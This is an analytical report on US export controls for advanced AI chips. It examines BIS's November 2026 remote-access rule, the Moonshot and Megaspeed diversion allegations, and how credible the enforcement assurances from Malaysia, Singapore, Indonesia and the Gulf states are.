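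The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, cleared up a different doubt, about whether sales to firms with Chinese parents still needed a licence. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this 2023 requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section that contained the new worldwide licence requirement. BIS abandoned the rule four months later, and exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS did not publicly confirm that it still applied until a year later.

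The guidance ended with a concession to data centres. "Bona fide operators" whose activities were otherwise consistent with the export rules did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". In June 2026, a Thai operator's supplier therefore needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese subsidiary, but the guidance did not require the operator to stop renting chips to one.

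In mid-January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled chips through cloud services. WilmerHale notes that BIS had called for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The Senate has not passed it, and BIS issued a rule in November without the bill's added power.

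Officials seem to have disagreed about that decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign that the agencies were split. A host government deciding whether to write matching rules into its own law might therefore wonder how long the American rule will last.

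### What section 744.24 requires

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in the Federal Register on 19 November as document 2026-23529. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and BIS is collecting comments until January 2027.

Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that serves certain companies above a set limit. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips involved. BIS will consider applications case by case.

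An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together if a network lets them share resources and workloads as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

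The rule also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that computing power is "for" a Chinese company if the data centre's customer, whatever its nationality, is training a model for that company, helping to train one, or providing models to it. The Singaporean engineering firm in the example above would count towards the limit if the server seller had reason to know about the firm's client.

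A seller that asked no questions used to be safer than one that asked and got an awkward answer. BIS now requires sellers to obtain the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

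An operator might be "unable" to answer because local privacy law or a confidentiality clause forbids it to identify its customers. Under this presumption, even an honest operator might then lose its supply of chips. The host's parliament could help by passing a law that allows or requires the disclosure.

Chips that arrived lawfully can also require a licence later. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though no chip has moved, and the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, with no exception for American operators abroad. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the new rule requires anyone who supplies chips without a licence to warn the recipient about this requirement.

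Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The threat is strongest against operators that want more chips. Those that already have enough have less to lose, although BIS could still put them on the Entity List or try to penalise them.

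An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, such as the videos in a social media feed. It applies only if the data centre provides the computing power exclusively for that purpose and the system does not generate new text, images or other content, or contain a model that does. The company relying on the exemption must report the Chinese customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it made.

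The exemption is sensible but hard to enforce. The same chips can rank videos and train a chatbot on the same day, and cloud operators often cannot see which they are doing. An official checking whether a customer qualifies may therefore have to take the customer's word for it.

The National Law Review points out that the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A host government under pressure to restrict rentals could fairly reply that the American rule doesn't restrict the same business at home.

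### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre exceeds the limit when it provides the covered companies with 758 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. The National Law Review's estimates for newer hardware are lower because each chip is more powerful.

| Nvidia hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
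|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack, with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks take up very little of a large data centre. The limit is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

A laboratory renting 757 H100s could still do serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Running around the clock, 757 H100s could complete a run of that size in about five months. Leading laboratories now use far more computing power for their best models.

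The limit appears to apply to the total computing power that a data centre provides to all the companies covered. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put their operator over the limit, since 800 H100s amount to about 12.7 million TPP. But one laboratory could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them reaching the limit. Training a single model across all ten sites would be difficult, and connecting them might make them "linked". The laboratory could still run separate experiments at each site, using 7,000 chips in total.

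Each of the ten operators could then truthfully report that it was under the limit. If all ten were in one country, its government could find the pattern by keeping a register of large rentals and their ultimate customers. A single server seller might not have that information, so a promise to keep a register would add something the American rule does not provide by itself.

### Was renting ever as lawful as it looked?

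BIS now maintains that some of the earlier rentals broke the law. In the preamble to the November rule, it says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly. It says the phrase also covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it used more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

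Several law firms had understood the rules differently. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), Chinese entities had been able to use restricted chips through rented capacity abroad, including in Southeast Asia. BIS's conduct supports the law firms' reading. BIS had told cloud providers since 2009 that their service was outside the rules, had asked Congress for a new power, and had not mentioned a 50% test in its May 2026 guidance.

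There is also a reasonable argument for BIS's reading, since the 2009 opinion and the 2023 rule could both be correct. The opinion concerned the service a cloud firm provides to its user, while the rule concerned the earlier shipment of chips to the data centre. A cloud firm might have exported nothing by renting out its servers, even though the company that sold it the servers needed a licence because it knew they were for a Chinese tenant.

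The legal basis for the new section is also in doubt. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS's power over exports, re-exports and transfers covers everything in the November rule, because an operator that rents out a server keeps it. An operator facing a penalty could argue in its defence that BIS lacks this power. A host state that had put equivalent duties into its own law could enforce them even if that argument succeeded.

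Even if BIS is right about the past, its 50% test left much renting unrestricted. A Chinese laboratory could have used 4,900 H100s, more than six times the new limit, in a data centre of 10,000 without counting as the primary user.

### The allegation about Moonshot in Thailand

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI unveiled a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable, an American model, by training K3 on Fable's output. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had accessed GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to an AFP article in The Straits Times, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

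Kratsios's accusation and Moonshot's release of a strong model are established facts, but the use of servers in Thailand is an allegation. The word "likely" shows that even the White House was inferring what the servers were for. AFP's article does not name the data centre or its operator, or give the number of servers or the dates.

Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July. China's government had rejected similar accusations before, saying that its progress in AI came from the country's own research and investment and from international cooperation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House. Neither AFP nor Hamit quotes the Thai government, whose officials would be best placed to find out which companies had imported GB300 servers.

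News reports also appear to differ on whether Moonshot owned the servers it used in Thailand, which matters legally. AFP's wording suggests that Moonshot acquired some servers and gained access to others in Thailand. The Reuters reporter Chiacu wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers and used them in Thailand, which suggests that it owned them. The table sets out what would follow from each version.

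| If Moonshot... | Position under US rules in July 2026 | What Thai officials would need to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Owned the servers in Thailand | The supplier needed a licence, because Moonshot's headquarters are in China | Accurate records of who owned the servers |
| Rented most of a data centre's computing power | A violation by the supplier on BIS's later reading, if it knew; many lawyers thought otherwise | The operator's customer list and usage records |
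| Rented a smaller share | Generally lawful | The same records, and a reason to ask for them |
| Used an intermediary | Depends on who bought the chips and for whom | The intermediary's own contracts, possibly from another country |

A reply from Thailand that no GB300 servers had left the country would have been consistent with all four versions. In a useful reply, Thailand would have said which operators had GB300 servers, how many they had, and whether officials had traced each large customer to its ultimate parent.

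In November, Bloomberg described documents showing that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers in China, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server had the usual eight chips, the deal was for 256 chips, or about 13.8 million TPP.

If the documents are genuine, they show that Moonshot had arranged to use restricted chips, which might make the White House's general accusation more believable. They do not show that it used any in Thailand. If anything, they suggest that some of its computing power may have come from elsewhere. Even if the Thai authorities did everything right, a Chinese laboratory could still have trained on restricted chips that reached China by another route.

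### What a host could truthfully say

Suppose that in July 2026 a Chinese laboratory was renting 2,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a Southeast Asian data centre. A local company had bought the chips for its own business, and the laboratory was using those it rented for ordinary commercial models. The laboratory's share of the computing power was a fifth, well below BIS's 50% test, but its 31.7 million TPP was more than two and a half times the limit that BIS would introduce in November. The host government could truthfully have made some reassuring statements but not others.

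| Statement by the host | True in this example? | What officials would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "No restricted chips have left the country" | Yes | Export records and a count of the chips |
| "There has been no illegal diversion" | Yes, if local law did not restrict renting either | A definition of "illegal" and "diversion" |
| "No Chinese-owned firm owns restricted chips here" | Yes, if it is true of the country's other data centres | Reliable ownership records |
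| "No Chinese firm rents more than 12 million TPP here" | No | Reports from operators on their large customers |
| "Nobody here trains models for Chinese firms" | No | The final purpose of every large rental |

An official in Washington could have correctly believed the first three statements and still not known that a Chinese laboratory was using the chips.

Probably no government can guarantee the last statement, because a customer can conceal whom it is working for. A host could more credibly promise steps that outsiders can check. For example, it could require every operator to identify the ultimate owners of any customer renting more than 200 advanced chips, ask whether the customer is working for anyone else, and report changes within a month. It could also give a named agency the power to examine the contracts and share what it finds with BIS. Some users would still lie, but officials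 would have a record to compare with payments and usage, and a false declaration could itself be an offence.

The host also needs to specify whose law such a promise refers to. Under the November rule, the operator in the example must obtain an American licence by 17 February 2027 to keep its Chinese customer. If it keeps serving the customer without one and the host has not changed its own law, a minister could repeat in March that there has been no illegal diversion. That would still be true under local law, but BIS would consider the operator in breach of American law.

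## How have the assurances of Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia held up?

Malaysia and Singapore have said since early 2025 that they will not let companies use their territory to get round American chip controls. Both have also said they do not enforce those controls, because the controls are another country's law. Indonesia has promised less. Singapore has done the most to act on its assurances, by charging people with fraud, but the case has not yet produced a verdict. Malaysia quickly introduced a permit for chips leaving the country, but its trade minister admitted in December 2026 that officials did not know who was bringing chips in.

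### Malaysia's permit rule

In early March 2025, after Singapore charged three men over servers sent to Malaysia, the Malaysian authorities said they had found no evidence of fraud involving Nvidia chips. Later that month the trade minister, Zafrul Abdul Aziz, promised tighter controls. He told the Financial Times that the United States wanted Malaysia to "make sure that servers end up in the data centers that they're supposed to", according to Gao and Hawkins in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*.

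On 14 July 2025, less than four months later, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips now needed a permit, according to SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). This was fast compared with earlier weapons scandals, after which governments took years to legislate. A November 2026 newspaper report mistakenly dates the rule to July 2026, possibly because Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of it that month (WTO, 2026). The rule covered only what left the country, although the Americans had asked where servers ended up.

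The legal text is also narrower than the announcement. The Malaysian trade ministry's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) copies the American performance thresholds, but it requires exporters to give the ministry 30 days' notice only if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips will support a "restricted activity". The Strategic Trade Act defines this as work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work.

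A trader in the southern state of Johor who wanted to send 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai company that runs a shopping chatbot would need a licence under American law. On a plain reading of the Malaysian directive, the trader would not have to tell the ministry, because nobody suspects a link to weapons. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners read the directive this way a month after it appeared, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* left open how closely the ministry would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary uses.

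The ministry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* is broader than the directive. It asks every exporter of a listed product to submit an assessment form, whatever the chips are for. The exporter has to identify the end user, the end use and the final destination. Careful companies will probably file, but a trader who didn't could argue in court that the Act did not require them to file anything.

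An application for a permit must include a re-export licence from the country of origin. For American chips, BIS will already have approved the shipment, so the Malaysian permit will stop few honest exporters. It is more useful against dishonest ones, because Malaysian police can make arrests in Johor and American officials can't. An individual who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about $2.4 million) or both, and a company faces a fine of up to twice that amount.

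Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, signed in October 2025, might have closed some of the gap. Its Article 5.2 deals with aligning Malaysia with American export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. In late November 2026 the government was still negotiating the tariff rate set in the agreement and expected the talks to last into 2027, according to Lowyat.NET's *Malaysian Firms Told To Avoid US-Blacklisted Companies Over NVIDIA Chip Issue*. The trade ministry also said that month that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, which suggests it did not yet consider itself bound to align with them.

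### Singapore and other countries' export controls

Singapore's first assurance repeated Nvidia's assurance about its own sales. On 1 February 2025, after reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore, the trade ministry said it expected companies like Nvidia to obey American law. It also cited Nvidia's statement that there was no indication DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore, Malay Mail reported.

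By 18 February Singapore's government had checked for itself. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that physical deliveries of products Nvidia sold to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. Critics had noticed that Nvidia attributed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore in its accounts. The figures differ because many customers are billed in Singapore for goods that go elsewhere. Tan's figure may well be right, but it doesn't show where those other goods went, and it may leave out Nvidia chips inside servers that other manufacturers sold.

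Tan's answer, published as *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), also said that Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act implements controls agreed by groups of countries or the UN. Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce controls that one country adopts alone, but it expects companies to "take into account" any that apply to them. Singapore Customs took the same approach in its *Circular 01/2025* (2025), which "encouraged" businesses to check their customers and end users.

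The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, defended this policy the same day. He said that two hundred countries could each issue their own export measures, and Singapore was not obliged to enforce them all. According to his *Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025), the onus is on the company, and Singapore has to be able to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington. This position is clear, and reasonable for a small trading state. An American official would know from it that diverting a chip is not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying about its destination might be.

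### The fraud case

Nine days after those speeches, Singapore charged three men with fraud. The police had received an anonymous tip-off. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said it did not come from any government. American suppliers had sold servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and the police suspected that somebody had lied about the final destination. Shanmugam did not know whether the servers had left Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, according to his ministry's *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He had asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

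The case has grown since then. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean companies, conspired to deceive the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that in July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies and the police said they had seized or frozen assets worth about S$56 million, with one house accounting for nearly all of that value.

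Singapore prosecutors charged a fifth person in November, and he faces 41 charges, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Two companies linked to him allegedly acquired 917 servers worth more than $100 million from one of the Aperia firms. Five people and six companies have now been charged, and the newest defendants are due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Aperia's former chief executive and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges against them. The authorities think the servers may have contained Nvidia chips but do not claim that all of them did.

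These prosecutions are the best evidence that any of the three governments meant what it said. A government that wanted the trade to continue would have little reason to raid 22 locations over an anonymous tip. But the prosecutors are relying on a fraud law, which covers deception and would not apply if a buyer told a supplier the true destination and the supplier shipped the servers anyway. To prove that a declared destination was false, the police may also need to show where the servers went, and those records are abroad.

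### Indonesia's commitments

Indonesia has made the vaguest commitments of the three. On 17 November 2026 a spokesman for its economic affairs ministry said the country remained committed to transparent and responsible trade "in accordance with international law", according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). American chip controls are not international law, so Indonesia could honour that commitment without helping to enforce them.

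In the best-documented Indonesian deal, Indosat, a telecoms company, paid about $100 million for 32 server racks containing some 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to rent to a customer it had already lined up, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. Indosat installed the chips in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal, and PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* summarises the findings but wrongly states that the chips went to China.

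Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with American rules at the time. INF Tech said it did no military research, and Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers were subject to the same regulation. Indonesia therefore broke no promise. The chips still gave one Chinese company roughly seven times the computing power that a data centre can now provide to such firms before its suppliers need a licence under the American rule of November 2026.

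### Megaspeed in three countries

American officials suspect that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips or use them remotely. The company denies this and says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, The Standard reported. By late November 2026 the American authorities had not announced any charges against it.

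The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS officials and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. This account comes from a joint statement by the two departments, which Mint reported.

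Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed separately since February 2025. Its home affairs ministry says it first learned of American interest in the company through the check on 24 June, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). By that account, the Singaporean police investigated the company for about four months without knowing that the United States had been looking into it since 2024.

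Nvidia has said that it visited Megaspeed's sites and found nothing wrong, but such a visit can confirm only that chips are present that day. To rule out diversion, the visitors would have to match the serial number of every chip sold to Megaspeed with a chip in one of its racks, and the company had subsidiaries in several countries. Nvidia also had an obvious interest in clearing a large customer. Its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed did not end the supply. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, trade records show that a shipment of Nvidia baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the chips, arrived for Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, on 18 November 2025, though the shipment may have been lawful.

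The Singaporean police investigated whether Megaspeed and other companies had sent servers to Malaysia and then on to somewhere else, contrary to their declarations. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed such an offence. They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. She left that day. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, so it may be hard to bring any of them to trial.

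Singapore blames part of its difficulty on the United States. It wanted information about Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers and gave only "limited cooperation". Singaporean officials asked the American authorities for help at a meeting in July, and the police have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025. The home affairs ministry says it has received little in return. When The Straits Times asked for comment for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply.

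The Justice Department referred the newspaper to its March 2026 announcement that it had arrested Supermicro's co-founder and two others, who allegedly sent about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. In April, Shanmugam told Parliament in a written answer, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026), that the United States had not approached Singapore to share information about any Singaporean involvement in that case. Prosecutors often withhold evidence during a live investigation, which may be why they gave Singapore so little, but a host can't do much about local companies if it isn't told which ones are under suspicion.

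The strongest but least reliable claim about where the chips went comes from a senior Indonesian official, whom The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) does not name. The official said that police had searched the company's local office earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request, and had reportedly found no chips, only server racks that seemed not to have been unpacked. He alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and said investigators believed that much of it had then gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

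Indonesia's police chief, Suyudi Ario Seto, contradicted him on 17 November. Suyudi confirmed that the FBI had made a request but said his officers were still looking into the matter and had not searched anything, according to Jawa Pos's *Ada Permintaan dari FBI, tapi Kapolri Bantah Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta*. The two accounts can't both be right, unless the official was describing a visit that the police do not count as a search.

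It also matters where the racks were. Megaspeed uses another company's office in South Jakarta and rents space on an industrial estate 45 kilometres east of the city. Empty racks would be more suspicious in a rented data hall than in an office, where nobody would expect to find thousands of AI chips. Shipping records that Reuters examined show that the Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request, Find Empty Server Racks* (2026). At least some chips therefore seem to have reached Indonesia, but whether they are still there is unproven.

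On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The department counts three of the seven in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. None is in Indonesia, which is surprising if most of the hardware went there. The department cited a risk of diversion, which is easier to show than actual diversion. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. If the inventory includes serial numbers and outsiders can check it against Nvidia's sales, it could settle much of the argument about smuggling, but it would not show who used the chips remotely.

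### What Malaysia's ministers said in November 2026

Malaysia's account of the same case changed within days. On 10 November Johari Abdul Ghani, by then trade minister, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later he said that if a company bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see what law he would use to investigate it.

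On 13 November the ministry denied ever clearing Speedmatrix and said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but only for routine monitoring. By 18 November Johari was describing investigations as ongoing, although he had still not seen documents showing that any tenant had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Publicity and American pressure seem to have changed the ministry's position, since the minister had seen no new evidence.

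Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that nothing indicated Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia. He added that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's account. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that he had asked Malaysia about the servers in the fraud case, and his ministry said it had also sought information from "destination jurisdictions" for its wider investigation. Perhaps the requests were informal or did not mention Megaspeed. Even so, Malaysian officials had known since March 2025 that Singapore suspected companies of sending servers through Malaysia.

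Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, offered a different reassurance on 25 November, saying that Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). That may be true, but it does not rule out smuggling, because smugglers do not apply for permits.

Malaysian ministers became more willing to act on American rules. Johari told data-centre operators not to operate in Malaysia unless they were prepared to comply with those rules. After the blacklisting, his ministry said it would tell operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The United States described three of the companies as Malaysian, but Malaysia says only Speedmatrix and MSFusion are.

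On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of importers so that officials could record them and monitor whether the equipment later left the country. Anwar told Parliament the same day that he would not agree to conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing and producing chips in Malaysia, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*.

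### Why a permit to leave needs a record of what entered

Malaysia keeps no list of its chips, so it cannot tell which ones are missing. To find out whether any have left illegally, officials would start with the number that arrived, then subtract those still in data centres and those that left with a permit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 restricted chips enter a country in a year. Inspectors count 7,000 in data centres, and exporters obtain permits for 500. The other 2,500 are unaccounted for, but officials who do not know how many chips entered cannot tell whether any are missing.

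The lack of records also weakens checks at the port. A customs officer who opens an outgoing crate labelled "computer parts" has no list of serial numbers to check and no importer to call, and so has to recognise a restricted chip by sight. An exporter who does not declare the chips runs a real risk of being caught only if somebody already expects them to be in the country.

Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, but importers must file customs declarations, which the government could have searched. Commercial databases showed the shipment to Speedmatrix in November 2025, a year before Johari told Parliament that officials did not know who the importers were. A search would have missed many shipments, because a declaration may describe an AI server simply as a computer, but it would have given officials a list of companies to visit.

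An American list would have gaps too. For more than two years, companies in countries like Malaysia and Singapore could buy advanced chips without an American licence, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. BIS therefore has no licence applications it could use to reconstruct those sales. Nvidia would know the first buyer, which is often a server manufacturer. The licences that BIS has required since November 2026 should make future lists much better, but they won't help find chips that arrived earlier.

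Malaysia plans to fill some of these gaps with a data-centre law, which the digital ministry expects to bring to Parliament in 2027. Operators would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many chips they import, though only for chips subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Inspectors could use the electricity figures to decide which sites to visit first, such as one where the operator declared 10,000 chips but used only enough power for 2,000.

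The weak point is that the duty would fall on data centres. A colocation operator may not know how many chips its tenants have installed, since some, such as Speedmatrix, bring in their own. An importer that sends its chips straight from a warehouse to the airport may have no data centre. Requiring every importer to register its chips' serial numbers and intended site would cover both cases.

There is even less information about customers. Malaysian rules have not required data centres to identify their end users, and in November 2026 the ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. It also asks them for some information about their customers, which is more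 than the Malaysian government was asking of operators.

### Was the main weakness will, law or sight?

All three governments had trouble seeing what happened to the chips, but for different reasons. The table gives a judgement for each, and the entries for Indonesia are especially uncertain.

| Country | Will | Law | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Mixed; quick to make a rule, slow to look for breaches | Covers some exports, but not imports or rentals | Very poor, even inside the country |
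| Singapore | Strong against fraud; unwilling to enforce American controls as such | Covers lies to suppliers and customs, but not diversion in itself | Good at home, almost none abroad |
| Indonesia | Unclear | Allowed a large rental to a Chinese company | Unclear; officials contradict each other |

Singapore cannot reliably track chips once they leave the country, and no Singaporean law could change that. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that the country did not have full information about where chips ended up, and that the United States had supplied only some of what Singapore had asked for. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, but he added that he did not want companies to use Singapore as a conduit. He proposed a mechanism for sharing information so that the United States could enforce its own controls. This defence is fairly convincing, because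 Singapore opened its own investigation, brought charges and asked for help before the scandal made it necessary.

Malaysia's defence is weaker. Johari argues that Malaysia does not make the chips, so the country that does should check the buyers and tell Malaysia who they are. He has a point, since the United States required no licence for most of these sales and had been investigating Megaspeed for two years. But the imports came through Malaysia's ports, and the government could have asked importers to register when it wrote the permit rule in July 2025. It proposed nothing similar until November 2026.

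Malaysian officials couldn't monitor the chips because the law did not require anyone to report them. The reason for that gap is less clear. Ministers may not have realised that an exit permit would be of so little use by itself, or they may have preferred not to burden an industry that accounted for more than a third of newly approved investment. The text of the permit rule gives some support to the second explanation, because officials copied the American list of chips in detail but tied the duty to report to weapons of mass destruction, which left out most of the trade that worried the United States.

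The request for a list of importers now makes it possible to tell lack of capacity from lack of will. If the United States provides the list and Malaysian officials visit the companies, count the chips and report what is missing, the earlier failure was probably due mostly to a lack of information. If they receive the list and do little with it, they can no longer cite that as the reason. If the United States does not provide the list, it will have little basis for blaming Malaysia for not knowing who the importers are.

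## How reliable are the assurances of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia?

The governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have more control over their countries' AI chips than those of Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia. The UAE's national security adviser chairs one of its main chip importers, so its government could hardly say, as Malaysia's trade minister told Parliament, that officials did not know who was importing AI chips. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Both governments are therefore better able to keep a promise if they want to, but outsiders are less likely to find out if they break it.

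### When a state vouches for its own company

G42 is an AI and cloud company based in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, and its parent company is his private investment firm, according to *Scoop*, an Axios article about the chips the United States cleared for Microsoft's use in the UAE in 2024. The chairman could order G42 to hand over its customer list, so an Emirati official who wanted to know who was renting its chips would not need a new law.

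In this respect, the Gulf's largest local buyers are like the few state-owned companies covered by China's 1997 promise on nuclear projects in Iran, a promise China largely kept.

State control also makes a report that finds no violations less informative. An Emirati investigator who found that G42 had served a barred customer would be accusing the national security adviser's company, whereas Singapore does not implicate itself when it charges a trader with fraud. Neither Gulf state has an opposition party that could force the records to be made public, as the West German parliament did after the Rabta scandal.

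A government that investigates itself could be very good at finding diversion and still tell outsiders almost nothing if it rarely announces what it finds. For example, if the chance of diversion is 30%, and officials run a search that would catch 70% of cases but would announce only one finding in ten, a "no evidence" statement lowers the chance only to about 28%. If they would announce every finding, the same statement would lower it to about 11%.

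The Emirati government also could not easily deny responsibility for a breach by G42, whereas Russia could blame underfunded institutes for helping Iran's missile engineers. The Emirati government therefore has a stronger reason both to prevent a breach and to conceal one.

### What the UAE and G42 have promised

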